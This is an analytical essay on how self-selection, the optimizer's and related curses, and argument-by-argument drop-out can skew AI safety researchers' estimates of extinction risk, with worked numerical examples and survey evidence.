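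Two variations are relevant to expert communities. When Barron and colleagues replaced one of the three group members with a computer that funded only successes, the human participants became more overoptimistic because the record looked even better. Neglecting selection can therefore do more harm when one's colleagues are competent. When everyone in a group saw the same die, the bias disappeared because the earlier investors had based their choices only on information that the current investor could also see.

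*What you see* describes an experiment closer to the case of like-minded colleagues. Some participants had to infer the content of signals they weren't shown, while a control group received the same information in full. Barron and colleagues describe the result as another case of people treating the data in front of them as representative. These are laboratory tasks with known rules and small stakes. AI safety researchers have heard of selection effects and may do better, but unlike the participants, they have no stated rules for how their colleagues came to be in the field.

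### Separating shared from private information

Palley and Soll propose a more sophisticated way to pool estimates, called pivoting. Each person gives an estimate and guesses the average of everyone else's. People know that others have seen the common evidence but not their own private evidence, so their guesses lean further towards the common evidence than their estimates do. The gap between the average guess and the average estimate shows which way the common evidence is pulling, and pivoting moves the final estimate in the opposite direction.

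In one example, an unselected crowd gives equal weight to common and private evidence, the target value is 5%, and the common evidence points to 20%. The crowd's average estimate in log-odds is −2.17, or about 10%, and its average guess about others is −1.78, or 14%. The cautious version of the method, the minimal pivot, adds the gap of −0.39 to the average estimate, giving 7%. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) recommends adding the gap twice by default, which gives −2.94, exactly the target value in this example.

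The method works well on ordinary crowds. Rilling compared several versions on twelve sets of experimental data, including calorie counts, grocery prices and basketball results, and the double correction beat the simple average in all twelve. In one set of coin-flip problems, the minimal pivot cut the typical error from 7.5 to 5.3 percentage points.

But the model assumes that private evidence centres on the truth, and selection on high estimates breaks that assumption. In an example calculated for this reference, the common evidence correctly points to 5%, and the survey covers only the 5% of the population with the highest estimates. Their average estimate is 0.15 in log-odds, or 54%. If they ignore selection when guessing what the others will say, their guesses average −1.40, or 20%, which leaves a gap of +1.55. The minimal pivot then raises the estimate to 85%, and the double correction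 raises it to 96%, because the method attributes the members' alarm to good private information and gives it more weight. If the members instead know their field well enough to guess its average correctly, the gap is zero and the estimate stays at 54%, so the method doesn't bring the estimate closer to 5% in either case.

In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) define bias as a group's systematic tendency to forecast too high or too low, information as the variation in forecasts that tracks what happens, and noise as the variation that doesn't. In these terms, entry above a threshold turns noise into bias, because errors that were random across the population lean in one direction among the people they brought into the field. This makes the errors harder to reduce. In a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, Satopää and colleagues found that training, teamwork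 and the selection of top performers all reduced noise, while only teamwork clearly reduced bias. A follow-up, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2022), found that simple averaging improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise.

The tournament also shows that selection isn't always harmful. Its superforecasters were the top 2% of participants, as selective a group as any in the examples here, and their forecasts had little bias and less noise than those of the other groups. The organisers chose them for past accuracy, whereas the entry rule for AI safety selects people for high estimates.

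The model is hard to apply to human extinction because extinction is a single event. Satopää and colleagues consider it difficult, and arguably impossible, to separate noise from bias for a single event, and their comparisons used between 87 and 191 questions with known outcomes. Researchers could instead give safety researchers and other machine learning researchers the same set of short-term questions about AI, wait for the answers, and estimate each group's bias. If the safety researchers consistently expected more trouble than occurred, that would suggest that selection, or something else, had raised their estimates. How relevant this would be to extinction depends on whether people err in the same direction on extinction as they do on short-term questions.

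## The optimizer's curse and what Bayesian reasoning corrects

A company that backs the most promising of several projects tends to be disappointed, even if its forecasts are right on average. A project the company overrates is more likely to look best, so its forecast for the project it picks is probably too high. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse.

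The basic example, quoted in the reference article *Optimizer's curse*, has three options, each with a true value of zero. An analyst measures each one with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and picks the highest reading. The highest of three readings averages 3/(2√π) ≈ 0.85. The chosen option is worth zero, so the expected disappointment is 0.85, even though none of the measurements was biased. With 30 options, the expected disappointment is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

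The curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart, because the analyst is then more likely to pick the best one. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their original paper gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. If the values are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. If they are three apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07. Because of a simulation error, the original paper reported an expected disappointment of only 0.22 for a spacing of one, so the curse fades more slowly than that paper suggested.

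The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the analyst is still right to choose the best-looking option, and only the forecast of its value is too high. Likewise, someone could be right to join AI safety and still overestimate the risk.

### One question, many judges

Smith and Winkler's analyst judges many options, whereas in AI safety many people judge one question and those with high estimates act. The arithmetic is similar because selecting high estimates favors those with upward random errors, whether the estimates are of different options or by different people. Since everyone is estimating the same value, the field resembles the case in which all three options have equal true values, where the curse is strongest.

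Suppose the illustrative population is split at random into groups of three, and the most worried member of each group enters the field. The selection shift is then 1.5 × 0.85 = 1.27 log-odds, and the field averages 16%. An entry threshold that admits the same number of people produces a larger shift, 1.5 × 1.09 = 1.64 log-odds, and an average of 21%. (Both figures were calculated for this reference.) The shift is larger because a threshold can admit all three members of a worried group and none from a calm group, instead of exactly one from each.

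The winner's curse is an older idea, from auctions. If several companies bid for an oil field that would be worth the same to any of them, the one with the highest estimate tends to win and to overpay. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) notes that everyone else in the auction thought the item was worth less, and that this may include everyone in the world with any interest in it. A sensible bidder therefore works out what the oil field would be worth if all the other estimates were lower, and bids no more than that. Bidders all judge the same question, as people in AI safety do, but an auction selects only the highest estimate, whereas the AI safety field includes everyone above the threshold.

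*The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks 2013) describes how someone who accepts any uncertain prospect whose estimated value exceeds a positive threshold will, on average, overvalue the prospects they accept, even when there are no rival prospects to rank. The basic model's entry rule is the same, except that many people estimate one prospect instead of one person estimating many. Marks calls the satisficer's curse the most general of the three curses. That seems right, since the highest estimate in any set has also exceeded a threshold, which is the second-highest estimate.

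In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg apply similar reasoning to actions that affect everybody. If several well-meaning agents can each take such an action alone, and each relies on personal judgment, someone will take it more often than is optimal. Suppose publishing a dangerous result would be a mistake, and 20 laboratories each have an independent 5% chance of making that mistake. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

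That problem gets worse as the number of agents grows, but the skew in the field's average doesn't, as long as the same share of the population enters. A closer parallel might be the founding of a field, which a handful of unusually worried people can do without anyone else's agreement.

Bostrom and colleagues' remedy is a principle of conformity, under which each agent gives weight to what the whole group would decide. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom and colleagues concede the historical record does not clearly support the principle. To correct an estimate of AI risk, a person would also have to conform to the whole population, because conforming to the field would not remove the shift caused by self-selection.

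### People who sort themselves by optimism

Two economic models more closely resemble a field that people choose to join. In *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, Van den Steen (2004) models rational agents with different prior beliefs, the beliefs they hold before seeing any evidence. Each agent chooses the action that seems most likely to succeed, and so is more likely to choose one whose chances they overestimate than one whose chances they underestimate. Van den Steen shows that the same mechanism makes people expect to outperform others, overrate the precision of their own estimates, and credit their successes to their choices while blaming failures on outside factors.

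Applied to careers, the model predicts that people in every field will think their own choice is unusually good. An AI safety researcher and a malaria researcher could each believe that the other overrates the cause they chose. This could happen without either being vain or careless, and each would usually be at least partly right about the other.

Hogarth and Karelaia model entrepreneurs who judge their own skill with some error, and show that a field can contain too many optimists even if the population is too pessimistic. In one set of simulations, potential entrepreneurs underrated their skill by 0.9 standard deviations on average, and the correlation between self-assessed and true skill was 0.5. In a market where only the most skilled 16% could succeed, 22% of those who entered still failed. They also count missed opportunities, where people who would have succeeded stayed out. These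 are hard to study because someone who never starts a business has no results to record. The equivalent in AI safety is a person who had the evidence to see a real danger but judged the danger minor and went into something else, so no survey of the field would include them.

*Why Entrepreneurs Fail*, an INSEAD Knowledge article for business readers, calls the finding a rediscovery of a 1984 result by J. Richard Harrison and James March. They showed that a decision-maker who picks the best-looking of several alternatives will usually be disappointed. The choice between starting a business and doing nothing is a simple case of this.

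The simulated entrepreneurs allow for the error in their self-assessments when they decide whether to enter. If self-assessment and true skill have a correlation of 0.5, someone who seems to be two standard deviations better than average expects to be only one better. Hogarth and Karelaia measure overconfidence by comparing true skill with the raw self-assessment. If entrants stated the discounted figure instead, they would be right on average. AI safety researchers could discount their own first impressions in the same way, which raises the question of how much of the selection shift would remain.

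### Entrants who discount their own readings

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse is to treat each measurement as uncertain and combine it with a prior, using Bayes' rule. This pulls extreme readings towards a typical value, a correction that statisticians call shrinkage. If the prior and the errors are both normal, the result is

estimate = prior mean + w × (reading − prior mean), with w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

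Here τ is the standard deviation of the prior, and s is the standard deviation of the error in a reading. A noisier reading gets a smaller weight w.

A passage from the 2006 paper, quoted by a commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, explains why shrinkage is needed. The raw readings are unbiased given the truth, so if many people measure the same thing, their readings centre on its true value. But a decision-maker has to estimate the true value from a known reading. The relevant estimate is the average true value across all the situations that could have produced that reading, and for an unusually high reading, this average is lower than the reading itself.

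Suppose everyone who might enter AI safety reasons this way. The target value varies across possible worlds and is normally distributed with a mean of −2.94 (5%) and a standard deviation of 3. Each person takes a private reading of it, with an error whose standard deviation is also 3, so w is 1/2. Everyone knows these figures and joins if their shrunken estimate exceeds 38%. In a world where the target value is 5%, the estimates have a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 1.5, exactly as in the illustrative population.

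Take an entrant whose reading is 3.24, or 96%. Shrinkage halves its distance from −2.94, which gives an estimate of 0.15, or 54%. Across all the worlds in which a person could get that reading, the target value averages 0.15. The entrant has no reason to expect further evidence to lower the estimate rather than raise it, and the same is true of every other entrant. In this sense each of them is calibrated. (The calibration is in log-odds. The probability of the catastrophe itself would be an average over percentages, which is slightly closer to 50%.)

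But in the world where the target value is 5%, the field still consists of the top 5% of the population, and its mean is 54%. The next table, calculated for this reference, shows the results for other worlds, each with a population of 2,000. It divides the normal distribution of target values into steps of one standard deviation.

| Target value | Worlds per 1,000 | Population's mean | Entrants per world | Field's mean | Field's error (log-odds) |
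|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 54 | 0.3% | 0.3 | 47% | +8.83 |
| 0.3% | 242 | 1.2% | 8 | 50% | +5.93 |
| 5% | 399 | 5% | 100 | 54% | +3.09 |
| 51% | 242 | 19% | 519 | 61% | +0.37 |
| 96% | 54 | 51% | 1,277 | 72% | −2.12 |
| 99.8% | 4 | 83% | 1,825 | 86% | −4.24 |

The field overestimates the risk in most worlds, but it is small in those worlds. In the few very dangerous worlds, well over a thousand people join, and most of them underestimate the risk. Across all entrants in all worlds, including the rare worlds not shown in the table, the overestimates and underestimates each total about 182,000 log-odds when calculated with unrounded weights, so the average entrant's error is zero. If each world counts once, however large its field, the field's average error is +3.16.

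Both averages are correct, but they apply to different situations. Someone who knows only that they have become an entrant should use the average over entrants, because they are more likely to be an entrant in a world with many entrants. An outsider judging how far to trust the field's mean is looking at one field in one world, so the average over worlds is more relevant.

The calibrated entrant's estimate also implies how many people should join the field, which an outsider could check. If the target value were 54%, about 27% of the population would join, so an entrant who learns that only 5% did should lower the estimate. A field of calibrated members can therefore remain skewed only as long as they don't know, or don't use, how many people stayed out.

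### What shrinkage does and does not remove

Shrinkage does help. If the same people had acted on their raw readings, with the same threshold and a target value of 5%, 21% of the population would have joined and the field's average would have been 77%. With shrinkage, 5% of the population joins and the average is 54%.

Shrinkage also stops the least reliable people from filling the field. Suppose the noise in some people's readings has a standard deviation of 9 instead of 3. Without shrinkage, 39% of them would pass the threshold by luck. With it, they give their readings a weight of only 1/10, so their estimates have a standard deviation of 0.9 and about 0.3% of them pass. Smith and Winkler's method similarly protects a company from choosing a project mainly because little is known about it.

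But shrinkage can introduce a shared error. When the target value is 51%, the population's mean estimate is only 19%, because everyone has shrunk a correct signal towards the same cautious prior. The field's mean of 61% is much closer. In this example, the field's mean is more accurate than the population's whenever the target value is above about 32%, which is true in just under a quarter of the possible worlds.

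The answer also depends on the prior, and commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* doubted there was an obvious way to choose one. With a prior centred on 1% instead of 5%, the entrant whose reading was 96% would end up at 34% and stay out. With a prior centred on 50%, the same reading would give 84%. The prior is supposed to describe how dangerous new technologies like AI are in general, before anyone looks at the details, and reasonable people disagree about that too.

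Unlike these entrants, Van den Steen's agents start from different priors, and each regards the others' priors as mistaken, so they still disagree after shrinkage. If the population's spread of 1.5 log-odds comes from private evidence, an entrant has good reason to move towards the views of people who stayed out, but if it comes from different priors, the entrant can argue that those people started from the wrong ones. Real disagreement about AI risk probably has both sources, and a survey that collects only probabilities can't separate them.

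In practice, people may not shrink their estimates enough. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* reports four studies in which students and managers were overoptimistic about the options they chose, and behaved as if they didn't realise that overestimating an option makes one more likely to choose it. Unlike motivated reasoning, the paper's explanation implies that the expectation was inflated before the choice. So if people's estimates of AI risk were already high when they applied for their first job in AI safety, that would point to selection rather than to commitment to the job.

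### Learning from people who stayed out

A decision not to enter carries information, just as the other bids do in an auction. Suppose the entrant at 54% learns that one colleague, with the same prior and the same threshold, considered the question and stayed out. The colleague's reading must have been below 1.99, or 88%, since anything higher would have produced an estimate above 38% after shrinkage. The effect on the entrant's estimate, worked out for this reference, is as follows:

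- The entrant's uncertainty about the target value has a variance of 4.5, and a reading adds 9. So the entrant would have forecast a colleague's reading of 0.15, with a standard deviation of √13.5 ≈ 3.67.
- The cut-off of 1.99 is 0.50 standard deviations above that forecast. Standard normal values below 0.50 average −0.51, so the colleague's reading was probably about 0.51 × 3.67 = 1.87 lower than forecast.
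- Each unit by which a colleague's reading falls short should lower the entrant's estimate by 4.5/13.5, or one third. The estimate falls by 0.62, from 0.15 to −0.47.

The estimate is then 38%, almost exactly the entry threshold, so one well-informed colleague's decision to stay out is enough to remove the reason for joining. If ten independent colleagues had stayed out, the estimate would be about 8%, calculated by numerical integration.

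If the one colleague had joined instead, the estimate would have risen to 82%. Joining is stronger evidence than staying out because it is less common. But this update is valid only if the entrant picked the colleague without knowing what the colleague had decided. Meeting someone at an AI safety conference and learning that they joined the field is no evidence, since everyone there did. The investors in Barron and colleagues' paper made a similar mistake when they learned only from projects that somebody had chosen to fund.

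For a colleague's decision to stay out to count as evidence, the colleague must also have assessed the risk. Most people outside AI safety never seriously considered joining, so an entrant can infer almost nothing about the evidence from their absence. Others would have joined if not for the salary or having to move to another city. Ten colleagues who stayed out after reading the same sceptical essay provide much less evidence than ten who thought the question through separately. An entrant who treated everyone outside the field as an informed dissenter would overcorrect.

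### Ranking threats before anyone joins

Selection may also have acted earlier, when people chose AI as a threat worth a field of its own. A blogger has simulated an evaluator who considers 100 possible causes of human extinction, estimates the probability of each and ranks them. The simulation has these assumptions:

- True probabilities follow a power law with an exponent of 2, starting at one in ten million. A threat ten times as dangerous is ten times less likely to turn up.
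- The evaluator multiplies or divides each true value by a random factor, which is within 100 about 68% of the time. The errors are independent and lean neither way on average.
- Any estimate above 100% becomes 100%.

In the median run, the evaluator overestimated the probability of the top-ranked threat by a factor of more than 50,000. In one run, it estimated the top-ranked threat's probability at 6.64% when the true probability was 0.00002%.

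The top threat was overestimated by a factor of about 1,000 with 10 threats instead of 100, and by a factor of about a million with 1,000 threats. Each change of one order of magnitude in the typical error changed this factor roughly a hundredfold. Even an evaluator who generally underestimated threats by a factor of 1,000 overestimated the top one about tenfold. The result reversed only when several favourable settings were combined, including few threats, small errors and a strong bias against predicting extinction.

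The blogger also compared speculative threats with better-understood ones of the same average danger. The leading speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the leading well-understood one but was really about a quarter as dangerous. If estimates of AI risk are much noisier than estimates of nuclear risk, AI could rank first for that reason alone.

This is the optimizer's curse in its original form, with one evaluator and many options. The ranking selects a topic, unlike the entry threshold, which selects people. If an influential early ranking overrated AI and everyone then read it, they would all share its error, on top of any selection shift.

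The blogger considers the power law the weakest assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. Under it, only one threat in 100,000 has a true probability of 1% or more, so the chance that even one of the 100 threats is that dangerous is about one in a thousand. Anyone who accepts this must already believe that a 5% risk from AI is very unlikely. Power laws describe the sizes of earthquakes, wars and terrorist attacks, but those are comparisons within one kind of danger. There is no record of extinctions from which to learn how danger varies between kinds. The blogger adds that moving the starting point of the power law leaves the factor unchanged, but this can hold only while estimates stay well below 100%, because a risk of 1% can't be overestimated by more than a factor of 100.

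The size of the error is also open to dispute. A typical error of a factor of 100 is 4.6 in natural logarithms, three times the spread in the illustrative population. With an exponent of 2, each extra unit of true danger on that scale is e times rarer, so the likely error in a given high estimate follows a bell curve centred on the square of the error's standard deviation. In a calculation made for this reference, a standard deviation of 1.5 gives a typical error of 2.25, which is an overestimate of e^2.25, or about 9.5-fold. That is still a large correction, but it is thousands of times smaller than the headline figure. However, the spread among people understates their total error, because it doesn't include any error they share.

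Another objection is that independent random errors should lead different people to put different threats first, yet AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics top most people's lists. The blogger replies that the groups making these lists have influenced one another since the early 2000s, so they may have inherited the same early mistake. Their agreement is then only weak evidence for the ranking, though it isn't evidence against it.

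Finally, the simulated evaluator estimates each threat only once, while real researchers look hardest at the threats that rank highest. More scrutiny would reduce the error if it brought in new, independent evidence. Scrutiny of asteroids has done so, because astronomers can draw on physics and a long record of past impacts. Nobody can run a comparable check on extinction caused by AI, so most of the scrutiny is people examining arguments and deciding whether to accept them.

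## Dropping out argument by argument

People usually hear the case for AI risk in pieces, over months or years, and can stop listening at any point. The entry threshold model instead has them decide once, based on a single estimate, whether to join AI safety. The economist Philip Trammell modelled the gradual process in a blog post, which Noosphere89 (2025) quotes at length in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*. In his model, people hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim and judge how strong the arguments are, with a random error that averages zero. Those who find the arguments too weak drop out. The others explain their remaining doubts, hear a second round in reply, and decide again.

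Suppose the case has four rounds, and each one convinces 70% of the people who hear it, whatever they thought of the earlier rounds. Starting with 1,000 people, a calculation made for this reference gives:

| Round | Hear it | Accept it | Drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| 2 | 700 | 490 | 210 |
| 3 | 490 | 343 | 147 |
| 4 | 343 | 240 | 103 |

Of the 343 people who heard all four arguments, 70% accept the whole case. But if all 1,000 had heard all four, only 24% would have found every one convincing.

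The 760 sceptics left at different points, and at each point most of the people who heard the same round disagreed with them. The 343 people who heard the whole case had all accepted the first three rounds, so they unanimously reject the objections of the 657 people who left during those rounds, who make up 86% of the sceptics. A believer can truthfully say that most people who know the arguments accept them, and that almost any sceptic's objection looks weak to nearly everyone who got further.

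None of this shows the claim is false. Noosphere89 adds that ability in some subjects is very unequal, so a small group might be right about something most people can't follow. To outsiders, that group would look much like one misled by a selection effect.

### Whether a weak case loses everyone

In the example, every round convinced most of its audience. One commenter on Trammell's post objected that a false claim with enough arguments behind it should eventually lose everybody, because the people who stay longest just happened to hear the most persuasive arguments first and will hear the weak ones and the counterarguments later.

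To test this, suppose a case should fail because each round's true strength is half a standard deviation of the error below the bar for continuing. A single round then convinces Φ(−0.5), or 31%, of the people who hear it. The outcome depends on what people carry over from one round to the next, and the table, calculated for this reference, compares three possibilities.

| How people decide | Hear round 2 | Hear round 3 | Hear round 4 | Accept at the end | Share of round-4 hearers who accept |
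|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each round on its own, with fresh errors | 309 | 95 | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Running total of all rounds so far, with fresh errors | 309 | 167 | 106 | 73 | 69% |
| Each round on its own, with half the error variance a lasting personal leaning | 309 | 163 | 106 | 76 | 72% |

The first row multiplies by 0.309 each time. For the second, let c(k) = Φ(−0.5√k) be the share of people whose total would be high enough after k rounds if nobody ever left. A standard result about random walks then gives the share still listening after n rounds:

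p(n) = [c(1)p(n−1) + c(2)p(n−2) + … + c(n)p(0)] / n, with p(0) = 1.

For two rounds this is (0.309 × 0.309 + 0.240)/2 = 0.167. The third row comes from numerical integration.

The commenter is right about the first row, where most people who hear the whole case reject it. In the second row, 69% of those who hear it all accept it, although it would persuade only 16% of people if everyone had to hear all four rounds. Someone greatly impressed by the first round can hear several poor ones before their overall impression falls below the threshold. A lasting personal leaning has a similar effect. Another commenter imagined a society in which half the people accept only scientific arguments and half accept only religious ones, so each half keeps investigating the claims that suit its own standard.

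Adding rounds shrinks the audience. In the running-total version, only 14 of the original 1,000 people remain after ten rounds, and eventually nobody does. But 79% of those who hear the tenth round still accept the case afterwards, so the group can shrink while still appearing to agree. If people keep a running total and also have lasting leanings, some never leave. About 24% of people have a leaning large enough to outweigh the weakness of the case, and further arguments cancel the fresh errors but not the leanings.

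The commenter's reply therefore holds only if the case for AI risk contains many arguments and a person's errors in judging them are mostly independent. The literature on AI risk is long, but independent errors seem less likely, since a person who finds one abstract argument about the goals of future machines persuasive will probably find the next one persuasive too.

The same commenter suggested that people who engage deeply may still have more accurate beliefs than people who left early, depending on the bar. In the running-total example, people who leave after the first round underrate the case by an average of 0.51 standard deviations of the error, while anyone still listening overrates it by at least 0.5, so neither group is clearly more accurate. A bar closer to the case's true strength would favour the people who stayed.

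### What the critics' replies reveal

Now suppose the case is good, with each round half a standard deviation above the bar instead of below it. Under the running-total rule, 569 of the 1,000 people accept the case at the end, or 97% of those who hear all four rounds, compared with 73 people and 69% for the weak case. So if a randomly chosen person who heard all four rounds accepts the case, the odds that it is good rise by a factor of only 0.97/0.69, or 1.4. If the person is instead chosen from the original 1,000, the factor is 7.8. As with the size of the field in the basic model, the number of people who dropped out is much better evidence of the case's quality than the opinion of those who remain.

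Raemon, a commenter on Noosphere89's post, thinks the quality of sceptics' replies is evidence too. Raemon was at first wary of the case for AI risk because clever people can argue for false conclusions, but took it more seriously after about four years of reading replies from critics who didn't seem to understand or address the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that bad replies are some evidence for the arguments, but thought selection limits how much anyone can learn from them.

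In the model, bad replies from typical sceptics are almost no evidence in favour of a case. Only 3.6% of sceptics of the weak case heard all four rounds, compared with 4.2% of sceptics of the good one. For both, about 24 out of 25 sceptics miss some of the arguments because they stopped listening. The replies worth judging come from the few who finished. If they had the time and ability to find a flaw and still missed the point, that would count in favour of the case.

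One commenter on Trammell's post had engaged with the main arguments and remained sceptical, and thought this was not unusual among people working on the problem. Raemon has since read critics who addressed most of the real points, and found that some of them changed which actions looked best, but not whether the risk was serious.

A weak first argument can also reduce criticism of the later ones. 1a3orn, whom Noosphere89 quotes, compares this to advance-fee scams, whose implausible stories drive away everyone except the people likely to pay. A movement with an off-putting first argument or an abrasive leader will hear fewer objections to its later arguments, even if nobody intended this. In the first example, 460 people left because they objected to round two, three or four. If the first round had convinced 20% of people instead of 70%, only 131 would have left at those later rounds, and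 70% of the people who heard the whole case would still have accepted it.

### Mistakes that nobody goes back to correct

Some of the people who drop out are making a mistake. Of the 1,000 people, 841 would accept the good case if they heard every round, but only 569 accept it. The other 272 drop out after an unlucky start that later rounds would have outweighed.

This is an instance of the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove and afterwards avoided cold ones too. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that learners who repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, because they stop trying those options and never discover their mistake. They do discover when they have overrated an option, because they keep trying it.

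The bias can arise even if people only sample less after bad results, rather than stopping. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considers a learner who samples an option twice, then takes ten more samples if the first two were good on average and only one more if they were bad. The option's true value is zero, the samples have a standard deviation of 1, and each learner's estimate is the average of everything they saw. The mean estimate across learners is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up below zero.

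Applied to AI risk, the same rule leads people who find the first evidence alarming to read a lot more, and people who find it reassuring to read only a little more. Suppose the target value is 5%, and each item of evidence is a reading of it in log-odds with a standard deviation of 3. The steps, worked out for this reference, are:

- The average of two items has a standard deviation of 3/√2 = 2.12. Half of the population gets an average above the target value, by 2.12 × 0.798 = 1.69 on average, and the other half is below it by the same amount.
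- The alarmed half reads ten more items, so the first two make up 2/12 of their evidence. Their error shrinks to 0.28, and their mean estimate is 6.5%.
- The reassured half reads one more item, so the first two make up 2/3 of their evidence. Their error shrinks only to 1.13, and their mean estimate is 1.7%.

If the extra items are independent, the people who kept reading are closer to the target value, and the people who stopped account for 80% of the gap between the two groups. The population's mean estimate is 3.3%, so it can no longer safely stand in for the target value, although it could in the basic model of entry. An outsider who measured only the gap could easily attribute most of it to the wrong group.

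Some of this effect remains even when learners allow for how little they have read. Denrell shows that Bayesian learners, who give small samples less weight, are right on average, but most of them still end up with estimates that are too low. In simulations with the same sampling rule, 53.4% did so when the samples were fairly precise and 57.7% when they were noisier. The low estimates were less extreme than the high ones because they rested on less evidence.

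One remedy is to listen for longer before rejecting a view. Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, but also makes people persist with bad options. Nobody can hear the full case for every religion, investment scheme and theory of history. It may therefore be sensible to stop listening to the case for AI risk after one poor argument, even if this policy often leads to the wrong conclusion.

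### Do sceptics know less because they stopped reading?

Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured concern and knowledge. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and about 10% responded. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The figure for scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems that become more capable than people, was 58%.

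The least concerned respondents knew the fewest of these concepts. Among people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, and accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in answers.

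Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with it. That would fit if learning the concepts makes people worry, but filtering would also leave sceptics less familiar with the concepts, even if the concepts never changed anyone's mind. These terms come up well into the case for AI risk, and people who found the first round unconvincing had little reason to go on, so knowing the terms indicates how many rounds a person has completed. As with the philosophers of religion, a single survey can't separate the two explanations.

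The makeup of the sample may also contribute. About 9% of respondents were safety researchers, mostly from an AI safety fellowship. They averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.27. A small group that is both very worried and very familiar with the terms can produce a correlation by itself. Field also warns that experts already interested in safety may have been more likely to respond.

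Part of the survey came closer to testing the learning explanation. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short passages, including warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a news article that didn't mention extinction, so people couldn't choose how much of the case to hear. Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but the change wasn't statistically significant, which is weak evidence against the learning explanation. However, the passages took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage. A course lasting several weeks, with sceptics paid to finish it, would be a much better test.

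### When the arguments themselves are selected

Trammell's model describes the selection of people and takes the arguments as given. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, claims that the arguments are also selected. A small, intelligent community has spent years developing the case that AI is dangerous, and no community has put the same effort into the case against. People who think the idea is absurd do something else, so their objections stay rough. A fellow forecaster whom Sempere quotes says the objections might hold up much better if these people had to work on them for years.

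A lopsided literature would mislead even a reader who never dropped out. Suppose there are 20 sound considerations on each side, each worth 0.1 in log-odds, so they cancel and leave the target value at 5%. If writers have found 16 that suggest danger and only 6 that suggest safety, someone who reads everything and weighs it correctly moves up by 10 × 0.1 = 1 in log-odds, to 12.5%. Everyone who reads the same literature shares this error.

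The imbalance also explains an experience that Sempere has heard people worried about AI risk describe. Newcomers each reject the case for a different reason, and in conversation each reason turns out to have an answer. But each newcomer brings a single objection, thought up recently and alone, to a community that has been preparing answers for years. The community could win every such conversation even if all the objections combined would defeat its case.

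A staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for very high estimates of AI risk, argued, among other replies, that the debate is old enough for the imbalance to matter less. A tenfold difference in effort matters little once people are looking for the thousandth argument instead of the tenth. In the example, if writers had found 19 considerations on one side and 16 on the other, a careful reader would reach only 6.6%. This reply works if the important arguments are limited in number and people have found most of them, but it is less convincing if AI keeps changing, since new kinds of systems bring new arguments on both sides.

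The staff member also argued that machine learning researchers far outnumber people worried about extinction, and have social and financial reasons to argue that their work is safe, but conceded that much of the effort to rebut the case has been shallow, enough for a casual argument or a newspaper column. Sempere pointed out that MIRI employs people to communicate its views and that no equivalent institute employs sceptics. The reply was that MIRI had published a list of reasons for being less worried, and that people who believe a risk is high will naturally write more about why it is high. A count of arguments on each side therefore can't show that anyone filtered them without some knowledge of how people looked for them.

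There is some evidence that people inside the field look for counterarguments. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) sets out the standard argument for extinction risk step by step and lists the gaps in it. Katja Grace has worked on AI risk for years and also led the 2023 survey of machine learning authors, so this list shows what a critic can produce after staying with the subject. It can't include objections that only people who left early thought of. Despite having doubts, Sempere still put the chance of catastrophe at around 10%, twice the machine learning authors' median, and mainly criticized estimates of 70% or more.

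## Choosing between safety work and other careers

Someone can fully accept the case for AI risk and still choose other work because it pays more or suits them better. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 78% of the AI experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only about 9% of the sample were safety researchers. A model of who enters safety work therefore needs to allow for motives unrelated to risk.

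Economists usually start from A. D. Roy's 1951 model of a community whose members can either fish or hunt. In the version in *Identification of Models of the Labor Market* (French and Taber, 2010), each person could earn one wage from fishing and another from hunting, and takes the higher one. The people who fish are then a selected group, because they all earn more from fishing than they would from hunting. Hotz (2011) points out in *The Roy Model of Self-Selection* that the gap between the average earnings of hunters and fishermen therefore doesn't show what anyone would gain by switching. In *Notes on Roy Models and Generalized Roy Model*, Heckman (2023) adds costs and uncertainty, so people choose the job they expect to be best and sometimes regret it.

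### The selection correlation

For a machine learning researcher considering AI safety, the comparison might be

advantage of safety work = pay gap + aptitude gap + taste + b × estimate.

The pay gap is what safety work pays minus what the person's best alternative pays, and it is often negative. The aptitude gap is how much better the person is at safety work, and taste is how much more they would enjoy it. The last term, perceived importance, is the only one that depends on the risk estimate, and b is the weight the person gives to each unit of log-odds. The person enters safety work if the total is above zero.

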